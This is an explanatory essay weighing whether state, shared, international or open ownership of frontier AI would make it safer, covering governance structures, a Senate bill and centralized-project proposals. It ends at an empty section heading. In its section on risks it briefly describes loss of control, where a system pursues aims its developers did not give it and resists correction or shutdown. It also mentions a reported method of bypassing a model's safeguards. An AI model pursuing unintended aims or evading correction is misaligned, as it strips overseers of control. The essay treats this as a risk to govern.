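# Would Public or Common Ownership of Frontier AI Make It Safer?

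## Forms of ownership and kinds of risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A few companies do most of that work. The American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded. The Chinese ones include DeepSeek and Alibaba. These companies compete for customers, engineers and chips, and answer mostly to private shareholders.

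Some politicians and researchers think frontier AI is too dangerous to leave wholly, or even partly, in private hands. They have proposed giving it to governments, groups of governments, or charities, or publishing it so that everyone has it. It is hard to say in general whether these proposals would make frontier AI safer, because people mean very different things by both "ownership" and "safer".

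### Control and income

An ordinary share in a company gives its holder a claim on the profits and a vote on who sits on the board. The board hires and fires the chief executive, so shareholders with enough votes control the company. Profit rights and control rights can be separated, and the US government acquired each kind in 2025. It took a stake of roughly 10% in the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto some corporate decisions, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The Intel stake is passive and came without board seats, as Thubron notes in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (2026). A Reuters columnist estimated in June 2026 that the stake had grown about fivefold in value, but it gave Washington no say in how Intel makes chips.

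For safety the difference matters a lot. Suppose a developer has finished training a model and can test it for three months and earn $10 billion, or test it for six and earn $8 billion because a rival gets to market first. A public fund with half the profits and no votes collects $5 billion in the first case and $4 billion in the second. The private shareholders collect the same. Three months still pays better for everyone who has a say, so the model goes out after three months. Change the fund's share to 5% or 90% and the ranking of the two options stays where it was. An owner with enough votes can choose six months, if it cares about the people the model might hurt. (It can also choose one month. Control makes caution possible and guarantees nothing.)

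The example is a bit oversimplified. Managers weigh money against conscience, reputation and the risk of prosecution, and these matter more when a fund takes most of the money. A fund could also spend its income on safety research. Both effects are indirect, and a third indirect effect could make AI less safe. A state that profits from an AI company may become less willing to investigate it or hold it liable for harm, as Kalash warns in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026). Kalash proposes putting any public stake in a separate fund and capping or suspending its votes. That would guard against political meddling, but it would also give up voting power that could be used to hold back a release.

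### The forms under discussion

Nationalization transfers a private company or its assets to state ownership and control. It is the best-known route to public ownership, but it leads to only the first of these arrangements.

| Form | Who decides | Who gets the income | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state ownership | Managers whom the government appoints | The state or the enterprise itself | The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal power company |
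| Government-owned laboratory with a contractor | The government sets the mission and the budget; the contractor hires the staff and runs the site | The contractor earns a fee | Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory |
| Public shareholding with votes | A public body, together with the other shareholders | All shareholders | Volkswagen, where the German state of Lower Saxony has a fifth of the votes |
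| Public shareholding without a say (a passive stake) | The other shareholders and the managers | All shareholders | The US stake in Intel |
| Public option | A public body, for its own system only | The public body, if there is any | Apertus, a language model from Swiss public institutions |
| International consortium | The member states, jointly | Usually nobody; the members pay the costs | CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva |
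| Non-profit | A board with no shareholders to answer to | Nobody; any surplus stays inside | OpenAI as its founders set it up |
| Commons | Each user, for that user's own copy | Whoever makes use of it | OLMo, a family of models whose weights, data and code the Allen Institute for AI publishes |

The forms can overlap. Apertus, for example, is both a public option and open for anyone to download. The forms also differ in how much they can influence private companies. Full state ownership replaces a developer's decision-makers. A public option puts no new limits on OpenAI or Google, and can affect their caution only by setting an example, competing with them, or training people who later regulate them. The contractor form puts a second organization between the public owner and the staff who handle the dangerous material, so safety depends heavily on what the contract rewards.

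A commons differs from the other forms of ownership because nobody is in charge of a model after its release. Whoever decides what to publish can do so carefully, but once a developer has released a model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run or alter it, no owner can recall them.

### Who owns the leading developers

OpenAI has been through more of these forms than any other developer. It began in December 2015 as a non-profit. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take outside investment and pay returns up to a fixed cap, with the non-profit's board still in charge. In October 2025 it dropped the cap and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. After this change, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the shares and the right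 to appoint the company's directors, while Microsoft held about 27% of the shares. Both percentages have probably shrunk since, because OpenAI later raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Foundation's right to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake, but the Foundation is now a large shareholder in the company it is supposed to restrain.

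Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its charter thoroughly separates control from income. The company listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 and reached a value of about $2 trillion on its first day, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). It has five classes of common stock but offered only one to the public, Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

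Anthropic's share structure separates much of the voting power from the profits. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. All the ordinary shares together, including those the public bought, carry the other 49.9%. Amazon and Google hold 14.6% and 13.4% of the company in a class with no general vote, according to the prospectus figures in Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The general vote fills only three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees who choose their own successors, fills the other four. The trust's share carries no economic rights, and the design calls for trustees with no financial interest in the company, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* The trustees who pick most of the board therefore would not profit from a faster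 release.

That is unusual for a company of this size, and it is the closest any leading private developer comes to control by people without a profit motive. Its value is disputed. The trust can only elect and remove directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks looks like a good governance body rather than a safety body. The founders do have money at stake, since they own about 10% of the company through ordinary shares, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price according to The Korea Times.

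The other American developers are parts of larger companies. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta are listed companies whose founders keep a majority of the votes through special shares. xAI merged into SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, in February 2026, and SpaceX listed its shares that June. Chinese developers are private firms or what The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls "quasi-private" ones. The Chinese government steers them through model registration, procurement and the allocation of computing power, but mostly leaves their ownership alone because it fears driving engineers away.

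### The argument over stakes in 2026

Public ownership of AI moved from think-tank papers into American politics over a few months. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. In June Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, called for the public to own half of each of the largest AI companies, with voting rights (AP, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*, 2026). TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* says his bill has virtually no chance of passing. President Trump said that same month that there was "something very interesting" about a public stake. By July OpenAI was reportedly discussing giving the government 5% of its equity, worth about $42.6 billion, on the idea that other American developers would do the same (Ziady, *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration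 a 5% stake*, 2026). When TIME magazine later asked Trump about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (quoted in Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). By December the federal government held stakes in 41 companies, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes the policy, and Trump was reportedly considering one in the chipmaker Nvidia.

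Most of this debate has been about money. OpenAI modeled the 5% stake on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil wealth and pays out the returns. Such a stake might be good policy, but by the reasoning above it would do little to make anyone test a model for longer. The Sanders plan is the exception because it would use the shares' voting rights.

### Soft nationalization

A government can also increase its control over private AI companies without taking ownership, through contracts, security rules and similar measures. This is called soft nationalization. The measures include safety reporting, limits on who may use a model, security clearances for staff, and priority government access to computing power. If a government uses enough of them, regulation becomes hard to distinguish from nationalization.

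The Cairo Review describes the likely American path in stages. The government first gains visibility through reporting rules and access to models for testing. It then moves to conditional permission, giving officials a say over certain training runs and releases. The third stage is operational integration, with classified versions of models and companies that depend on defence contracts. Outright seizure is an option only if these steps fail or a crisis hits, since it would raise questions of compensation, liability and constitutional law that no court could answer quickly. A badly frightened government would be less deterred by those obstacles, so the forecast depends on there being no great shock.

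The US government has already begun to influence the release of frontier models. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary route for developers to give the government access to new models before release. Around the same time, the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5, apparently over a method of bypassing the model's safeguards, although it published no evidence. Ziady reports that, according to a source who spoke to CNN, the White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. Both interventions came while the 5% stake in OpenAI was still only under discussion. They matter more to the question of who can delay a dangerous model than the debate about that stake does.

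They don't show that such control makes things safer, though. Officials, cloud providers and the companies seem to have improvised the Fable 5 decision. And early in 2026 the Pentagon pushed for fewer restrictions, opposing Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

### What "safer" covers

Accidents are harms that nobody intended, caused for example by a developer that tests a system too little or misunderstands what it has built. The extreme case is loss of control, in which a system pursues aims its developers did not give it and they can no longer correct it or shut it down. Ownership affects these risks by influencing how much time and money go into testing and how employees are treated when they say a model is not ready.

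Misuse is intentional harm done with a system that works as designed. The standard worries are cyberattacks and biological weapons. The risk depends on who can get access to the model, whether by buying it or stealing it. Anthropic cited the risk of misuse as its reason for offering Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected organizations. Governments can also misuse AI, against other countries or their own citizens, so a change of owner may just give the model to a different potential misuser.

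The third danger is conflict between states. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive military advantage from AI has a reason to rush its own AI development, sabotage the rival or, at worst, strike first. This danger depends as much on the owner's nationality and loyalties as on how carefully the owner works.

When Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, named misuse, loss of control and economic disruption among the risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Economic disruption is a real worry, and a public claim on AI profits could help with it. But it is a different problem from misuse and loss of control, and much of the appeal of public stakes comes from treating them as the same problem.

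A form of ownership that reduces one danger can easily increase another. Publishing a model's weights lets outside researchers look for flaws that its maker missed, which should reduce accidents, but it also gives the model to people who will strip out the safeguards. A government laboratory with guards and clearances is harder to steal from than a start-up, but to other countries it looks much more like a weapons programme. The Cairo Review argues that the more Washington treats frontier AI as a security asset, the more reason Beijing has to see American developers as part of a national-security project and to pull its own developers closer in response. An international consortium might ease that rivalry among its members, but it would have to give staff from many countries access to the same secrets. Even soft nationalization involves a trade-off, because each time Washington restricts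 an American model at short notice, it gives customers another reason to switch to an open model, often a Chinese one, that no government can withdraw.

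## The case for public ownership

The argument that public ownership would make frontier AI safer starts from the motives of the present owners. Owners who want profit will take more risk with other people's lives than those people would accept, and outside rules can't fully correct this. Its advocates rarely set it out step by step, but put together from several of them it runs roughly like this:

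1. Investors reward speed. A developer that releases a strong model first makes more money than one that waits.
2. Most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who own no part of the company.
3. A company's promises to be careful give way when its competitors are less careful.
4. Regulators know less than owners about what a company is building and how dangerous it is.
5. So the decisions about what to build and release should move to a body that answers to the people at risk.

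The claim about speed rests on how quickly models lose value. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan E. Sanders (not Senator Bernie Sanders) point out that a frontier model costs a lot to train and is out of date within months. If a model can earn good money for nine months, three extra months of testing use up a third of that time.

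Suppose a developer can earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model three months early, but doing so adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that costs the world $5 trillion. The expected damage is $5 billion, so the world would be better off if the developer waited. But a company can't lose more than it has. If it is worth $1 trillion, its owners' expected loss is only $1 billion, and releasing early is still profitable. The other $4 billion is a hazard externality, meaning danger that one developer's speed creates for others and that the developer therefore ignores. Human extinction would kill the owners too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but each owner would be taking into account only one of the eight billion lives at risk.

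Schneier and Sanders question AI companies' promises by pointing to the origins of OpenAI and Anthropic. They say that people who feared what companies like Google would do with AI founded both, but that market incentives then turned both into companies that guard investors' money. Others judge the two companies' conduct more kindly. The argument holds even if the founders are sincere, because a company that waits while its rivals don't will lose customers, and the dangerous model will arrive anyway. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mused in March 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought such a project unlikely. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

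Some Anthropic researchers say that AI could kill everyone. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) complains that people outside the company can't tell whether this is an honest warning or a way of making the product sound powerful before a share sale. He calls AI a weapon of mass destruction and its owners untrustworthy oligarchs. He is unfair in places. Anthropic drafted a bill that would let regulators block models that risk killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, and Ackerman treats this as a request for permission to harm up to 50. A threshold for blocking a release doesn't make the harm below it acceptable. His point that outsiders can't judge the company's warnings still holds, because it doesn't depend on this example.

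These criticisms of private owners support public ownership only if a public owner would be more careful. Advocates mostly treat that as obvious because a government answers to its citizens. A US agency would care about far more of the potential victims than a few thousand shareholders do, but Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and the agency would have no duty to the other 96%.

### The nuclear comparison

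Charles Jennings, who used to run an AI company, called for nationalization in *There's Only One Way To Control AI*, a 2023 Politico essay that Portside republished. The essay opens in 2014, when his laboratory was training NeuralEye, an image-recognition system from the Mars Rover programme, to match different photos of the same person. For fun, a colleague gave it a photo of his eight-year-old son, who had Down syndrome and, to Jennings, looked nothing like his father. The system's data contained 14,000 faces, including the father's but not the boy's, and it ranked the father as the third-closest match. The engineer who had written the algorithm couldn't explain how it had done this.

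Jennings concludes that transparency laws won't achieve much, since he had access to every part of NeuralEye and still doesn't understand what it did. He also thinks Congress is too slow and too poorly informed to write good safeguards; more than one politician asked him why people couldn't just unplug a wayward AI. He wants the federal government to take over the most advanced models, which he calls the "nuclear reactors" of AI, and have a Humane AI Commission staffed by experts govern them. He writes that leaving these models with technology companies would be like President Truman entrusting nuclear bombs to Westinghouse, a private manufacturer.

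His case rests mainly on the ignorance of regulators, and the NeuralEye story supports it less than he wants. If the engineer can't say how a system works, a government owner can't either. Ownership would let the commission refuse to release a system that nobody understands, but a licensing agency could have that power too. The nuclear precedent is also less clear-cut than the Westinghouse line suggests. According to an opinion piece in The Hill, the government owns the infrastructure and private companies operate it under the model of the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over the American nuclear programme in 1946. Westinghouse later ran federal nuclear sites under contract.

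The economists Taimur Baig, of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, also compared AI to nuclear technology in May 2026. Their podcast episode, DBS's *AI and National Interest with Dr. Anthony Annett*, lists four arguments for public ownership: public safety, strategic importance, distributional fairness and "common imperative". On safety, according to The Business Times' *Who should own AI?*, they argue that AI, like nuclear technology, can do both great good and mass harm. Someone could use it to disrupt a power grid or design a lethal pathogen. States control nuclear technology everywhere, so perhaps they should control AI too.

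This argument relies on the scale of harm to outsiders and hardly at all on the profit motive. If the worry is that criminals will get hold of a model, it needs good security and controls on who may use it, and a private company might provide both. States own nuclear weapons, but private companies own most American nuclear power stations and run them under federal licences, so the nuclear comparison supports strict regulation about as well as it supports public ownership.

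The Business Times article, which opposes nationalization, also argues that uranium can be kept under guard, while AI is code and know-how that has already crossed borders. Even so, it says the nuclear comparison is strongest for the few most capable models, and that the state should "hold the keys" to any system capable of a meltdown. Baig and Annett want something close to this for those models.

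### The Sanders bill

Bernie Sanders has gone further than the other advocates by writing a bill. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a New York Times article of June 2026, he described a "very real fear" that AI could act independently, with catastrophic results. He told Fortune (2026) that the companies' goal is "to make as much money as they can", without concern for the effect on the public. He proposes that the public take half of the companies' shares and use the voting rights that come with them.

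The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time tax on companies with more than $200 million a year in AI sales. They would pay the tax in new shares, enough to give the government half of the total. Existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. The government would get half of each class of share, so founders couldn't keep control through special voting stock. Companies with other businesses, such as Google and Meta, would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days.

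A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares and place directors on the companies' boards. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists that congressional leaders supply, with at most four from one party, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. (The Supreme Court has been weakening that kind of protection since 2020.)

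In his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders said the public must be able to slow AI down and that his bill does "precisely" that. The bill's text supports him only in part, because it gives the commission no authority to test a model, license it or halt its training. The commission would have the powers of a large shareholder and an instruction to promote five unranked goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency.

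A company director who votes to hold back a profitable model risks a lawsuit from shareholders. One provision of the bill would improve safety by protecting the fund's directors from such suits when they put the five goals ahead of profit.

Half of the votes would not let the fund stop a release by itself, however. Managers usually decide when to release a model, and the board overrules them only if a majority votes to. If the fund's directors held half of the seats and wanted a delay, but the other directors didn't, the vote would be tied and the model would be released. The fund could block actions that need the board's approval, such as a merger, but it would need at least one other director's vote to delay a release. *First, Do No Harm* (2026), the AI plan from Abdul El-Sayed's Senate campaign in Michigan, would avoid this problem by having the public appoint or elect half of the directors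 plus one. It would also write into company charters that companies may not sacrifice public safety for profit.

The bill also bars the commission from using its votes in rival companies in any way that coordinates "the competitive conduct of such companies". This is an ordinary antitrust precaution, but it affects a central part of the safety argument. If careful companies lose because their rivals won't delay releases, a body that owns half of each company is well placed to make them all delay. The bill appears to forbid this, since release dates are a large part of how AI companies compete. The commission could probably still press each company separately to test more.

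According to the bill's official summary, a commissioner would have "AI safety expertise". But the bill requires experience in developing, deploying or governing AI, so a sales executive who had left the industry two years earlier might qualify. The payouts could also discourage caution. Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion and proposes paying out 5% a year, or a little over $1,000 for each American. If a long delay cut AI share prices by a tenth, each American would lose about $100 a year, and some voters would blame the commissioners.

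Sanders introduced the bill, S. 4825, on June 18, 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee that day. In August, BillTrack50 (2026) still listed him as the only sponsor. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Failed companies as national laboratories

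Schneier and Nathan Sanders would wait for the market to fail before the government steps in. They suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic may never be profitable, because their models are expensive to run, and open and Chinese competitors give away similar ones. If investors give up on the two companies, Schneier and Sanders would have the government take them over and split each in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory under Congress's supervision. The data centres would become utilities with local or regional owners and regulated prices. The public would decide how much training is worth its cost, instead of companies competing to impress investors with training runs. Researchers would earn civil-service pay, and any who objected could leave.

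*On the Need for an AI Public Option*, an earlier essay on Schneier's website, had called state control of private enterprise "anathema" in American political culture. The August proposal goes further, but it would take effect only after investors stopped funding the AI companies, which looked unlikely after Anthropic's stock market debut in November. The timing is also odd for a safety measure, because the plan rests on the claim that investors push companies to act badly, yet it would leave the companies alone while that pressure was at its worst.

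### Safety and fair shares

Only one of the ten findings that open the Sanders bill mentions safe development. The rest are mostly about wealth. According to these findings, AI companies took the work of writers, artists and programmers without paying, and other public funds already share out the income from resources such as oil. A column in Daily Maverick, a South African news site, also cites the decades of publicly funded research behind AI.

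These may be good reasons for the public to get some of the profits, but they have little to do with safety. The writers would still have a claim if AI were harmless, and a model could still help someone make a pathogen even if the company had paid for all its training data. The remedies also differ, since a tax or a passive stake could settle the claim to a fair share, while a public body with a veto over releases could reduce the danger without collecting any money.

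Much of the wider campaign for public ownership is about the economy and democracy rather than accidents or misuse. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is concerned with unemployment and a collapse in AI investment that would drag down the economy. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) want the public to have a say in how a few companies change work and public debate. Their argument is closer to the safety case because both require the public to have votes as well as income.

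### Whether regulation could do the same work

A government can restrain a company without owning it. The Business Times article proposes requiring developers to test and certify high-risk systems before release, submit to independent audits and report harmful incidents. A proposed California ballot initiative would go further. It would create a state commission that could limit the growth of a system's capabilities if the company's safety plan was inadequate, according to the state attorney general's summary, *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies*. The initiative's text makes the same point about outsiders as the case for ownership, comparing AI companies to polluters who should bear the cost of their pollution. On paper, the commission would have more direct power over safety than the Sanders fund.

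Jennings replies that laws can't keep up with AI and that legislators don't understand it well enough to write them. This is a weak reason to prefer ownership, since the same legislators would have to design, fund and oversee his commission.

A better argument for ownership over regulation is that an owner decides everything the law leaves open. If tests show a model behaving strangely in a way no rule covers, a regulator needs legal grounds to stop the release and may have to defend them in court for months, while a majority owner can refuse to release the model. Advocates also expect an owner to know more than a regulator, but this depends on the form of ownership. Board directors learn most of what they know from managers' reports, and an inspector based in the laboratory with a right to see every test result might learn more.

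The strongest argument for public ownership over regulation is that a public owner that wanted to be careful wouldn't need to be forced. A regulated company still wants to move fast, so it lobbies for weaker rules and looks for gaps in the existing ones. Critics object that a public owner would also be slow. American Action Forum, a think tank, warns that government directors would hold back innovation, and an article in The Business Times concedes that nationalized laboratories might build safer AI but says it would probably be less capable. Someone worried about catastrophe may gladly accept that trade-off, provided a less careful developer elsewhere doesn't take the lead.

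## The case for one government-led project

Some people want the state to take charge of frontier AI mainly because careful developers can lose to careless ones. Their case doesn't depend on disliking profit. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who made the best-known version of this argument in June 2024, calls himself a "big believer" in the American private sector. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, and then founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

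In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that companies can't protect their models from a determined foreign state. In his view, a single project could have better security and would end the race between American developers. Pooling their chips and researchers would also put the project further ahead of China, and it could then "spend some of our lead" on making the systems safe.

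A centralized project is one government-led effort that replaces several competing developers in a country or alliance. It doesn't have to involve nationalization. Aschenbrenner expects the companies to merge more or less voluntarily and to work with the Pentagon roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He mainly predicts that some version of this will be under way by 2027 or 2028, whether or not it is a good idea.

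Like Jennings, he compares AI to nuclear weapons and doesn't want companies in charge of it. He expects superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans, to be the most powerful weapon in the world. He argues that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the AI companies' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

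### Keeping the weights from spies

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. RAND, an American research institute, grades protection against such theft on a scale of one to five. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge wrote in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) that no AI company had reached level three, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a determined state takes level four or five. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier laboratory already.

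Belfield argues that a company won't fix this by itself. Staff at the top levels might have to work in cramped, windowless rooms without their phones, tell investigators about their finances and sex lives, and ask permission to attend conferences abroad. Many would quit, and research would slow. A company that imposed these rules alone would fall behind, and in the United States it couldn't lawfully turn away foreign citizens unless the government required it to.

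That is a good argument for the government to impose security on every frontier developer and help pay for it, but a weaker one for merging them. A single project would have fewer sites to guard, but a spy who got in could take everything. The Manhattan Project was a secret military programme, but Klaus Fuchs and several other spies passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

### How a merger creates a lead

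The lead that matters for safety is the one over the nearest competitor that won't wait. Suppose one American company is two months ahead of another and ten months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If it stops for three months to run more tests, the second American company overtakes it. If the two companies merge, the project can stop for up to ten months before the Chinese developer passes it. This argument depends heavily on security, because most of that lead disappears if spies copy the model's weights.

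Pooling chips could also widen the gap. Belfield thinks the largest training runs in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4's did in 2022. That is a little over threefold growth each year, so a project with three times the chips of any one company could train today what that company would train in about a year. This estimate is rough because progress also depends on ideas and data, and merging would provide the gain only once.

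A lead from bigger training runs, unlike a lead from merging, leaves less time to prepare before a dangerous system exists. If the project builds such a system a year early and then waits a year, the world gets it on the same date as before, but researchers have traded a year of preparation for a year of studying the real system. That may be a good trade, since some flaws probably can't be studied until a system has them. It is a terrible trade if the project doesn't wait, because researchers lose the year of preparation without gaining the year of study.

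### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a government AGI programme first among the recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. All 12 members approved the report. The commission asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", which puts government orders for them ahead of other customers' orders.

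The recommendation sets no safety condition and doesn't require the companies to merge, stop competing or improve their security. A programme on these terms could therefore speed up several rival developers at once. The country would then bear the costs of a Manhattan Project without combining the developers or tightening their security, which are the parts of Aschenbrenner's argument that might improve safety.

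### Companies, one country or several

Belfield prefers a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading companies. He ranks three possible projects from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on seven criteria.

| Criterion | Meaning | Companies | One country | US and allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People accept the process as fair, and the benefits spread widely | 3 | 2 | 1 |
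| Secure | Thieves can't take the system | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | Nobody deploys a system before rigorous tests show it is safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | No harmful race that leads to shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | Little risk of provoking instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | The project's owner is unlikely to abuse the system | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It could actually happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

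The national project does surprisingly badly in Belfield's ranking. If the seven criteria count equally, which he doesn't claim, it ties with the companies at 16 points, while the allied project gets 10 (lower is better). He thinks a national project would guard its secrets best, but other countries would fear it and might race or threaten conflict in response. He ranks a purely American Manhattan Project worst of the three for racing.

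Allies would bring money, electricity and researchers. They also control parts of the chip supply that America can't yet replace. ASML, a Dutch company, makes essential chipmaking machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. A project with all of this would have a clear lead, so Belfield expects it to be under less pressure to cut corners. Allies would want evidence before they agreed to a risky decision, and they could leave if they didn't like what they saw.

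Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which several allies share the costs of an American-led project and a private contractor builds the aircraft. The AI partnership would begin with a pilot training run and grow if that went well. It would later absorb the remaining developers by getting priority access to the newest chips, and might eventually let rival countries monitor its work. The US government would probably keep the final say. Belfield admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

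The ranks don't show how big the differences are. He ranks the allied project safest largely because it would have a lead and time to be careful. This partly assumes that the project would use that time to be careful, which is the disputed point he needs to show.

### The CERN and Intelsat models

CERN was created because particle accelerators had become too expensive for universities and then for small countries. The AI researcher Gary Marcus publicly suggested a "CERN for AI" in 2017. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy notes that the name now covers joint training of frontier models, socially useful applications and basic safety research.

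The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, argues that making frontier AI reliable is an unsolved scientific problem that Europe can't leave to foreign companies or to regulation alone. Under its earlier name, ICFG, it proposed a budget of €35 billion and several parallel lines of research into trustworthy AI. Public money could pay for research that companies neglect, so this part of the safety argument doesn't depend on the project being ahead.

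The laboratory would still need frontier models to study, and Chatham House, a London think tank, notes that this would require privileged access to the companies' models. If it built its own, it would stay two or three generations behind unless everyone else paused, according to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*. It would also be one more competitor. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues (2025) want "AI bridge powers", roughly the capable countries other than the United States and China, to build frontier models together, mainly to protect their sovereignty. That may be reasonable for those countries, but it doesn't end any race. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, argues in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the bigger obstacle is the lack of a detailed plan that suits companies and governments.

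Intelsat is a closer model for a project that replaces its competitors. The United States and its allies founded it in 1964 to run a global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with about 60% of the votes but needed some allied votes for important decisions. The negotiations took only two years, partly because the members signed a temporary agreement and postponed the harder arguments. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for over a decade.

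The research group's later plan, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the group describes as tentative work in progress, would create an "Intelsat for AGI". Nine founding countries would stop large training runs outside the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI. The project's training runs might be three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. AGI would arrive sooner, in exchange for the ability to stop and start development. America would hold 52% of the votes and the other eight founders 15% between them. Countries outside the project that agreed not to train frontier models would get a share of the profits and promises about their sovereignty. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that excluded countries might otherwise steal the weights, skimp on safety or attack.

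The Intelsat proposal also gives allies a way to block America. Releasing a model would require two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so America would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, if that proves technically possible, and each would have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

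### Would a government spend its lead?

The weakest step in the case is the claim that a government would use its lead to be careful. Aschenbrenner doesn't claim much confidence in it. He imagines officials who see worrying test results and are considering whether to delay the next training run by three months when they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He asks what they should do but doesn't answer. He isn't sure a government would be competent to decide, but he is sure that start-ups would be worse.

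He also wants superintelligence to rebuild the American military, protect power grids from hackers and stop hostile states from building their own. Each of these jobs gives the government a reason to switch the system on quickly. Generals and safety researchers would compete for the same ten months, and the officials running a programme that Congress had created for "racing" would find it hard to side with the researchers.

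The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent because the Americans had a huge lead and didn't slow down. Fear of a German bomb drove the project's early work, but Germany surrendered in May 1945 without one, and the Americans tested theirs ten weeks later. The war with Japan gave them another reason to continue, though Japan wasn't close to a bomb either.

A government can also be ahead but believe it is not. Belfield blames secrecy for much of the Cold War panic over the "bomber gap" and "missile gap", when Americans wrongly feared that the Soviet Union was overtaking them. A secret AI project could easily make the same mistake about China and act as if it had no lead when it had a comfortable one. He suggests protecting whistleblowers, allowing open argument inside the project, and having Congress and the courts oversee it.

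Intelsat offers some evidence on the other side. The telephone company AT&T had planned a satellite system that would probably have produced an international network sooner, but the US government chose a different technology because it would reach poor countries and suit the military better. So a government-led project can turn down the fastest option for the sake of another goal. In this case, though, the government's goal was influence, and the delay carried little risk of losing to the Soviet Union.

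Giving allies votes is the most convincing answer, because it doesn't rely on the leading government's good intentions. But even Forethought's plan has a gap. It lists releasing a model among the decisions that need a two-thirds majority, but not starting the next training run, so America's 52% could be enough to keep building. A safety policy requiring two-thirds approval from the members might close the gap if it covered training and the work that AI systems do inside the laboratory. Otherwise, the allies could block the public release of a dangerous model, but the project could still use it to build a more dangerous one.

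## The case against state ownership

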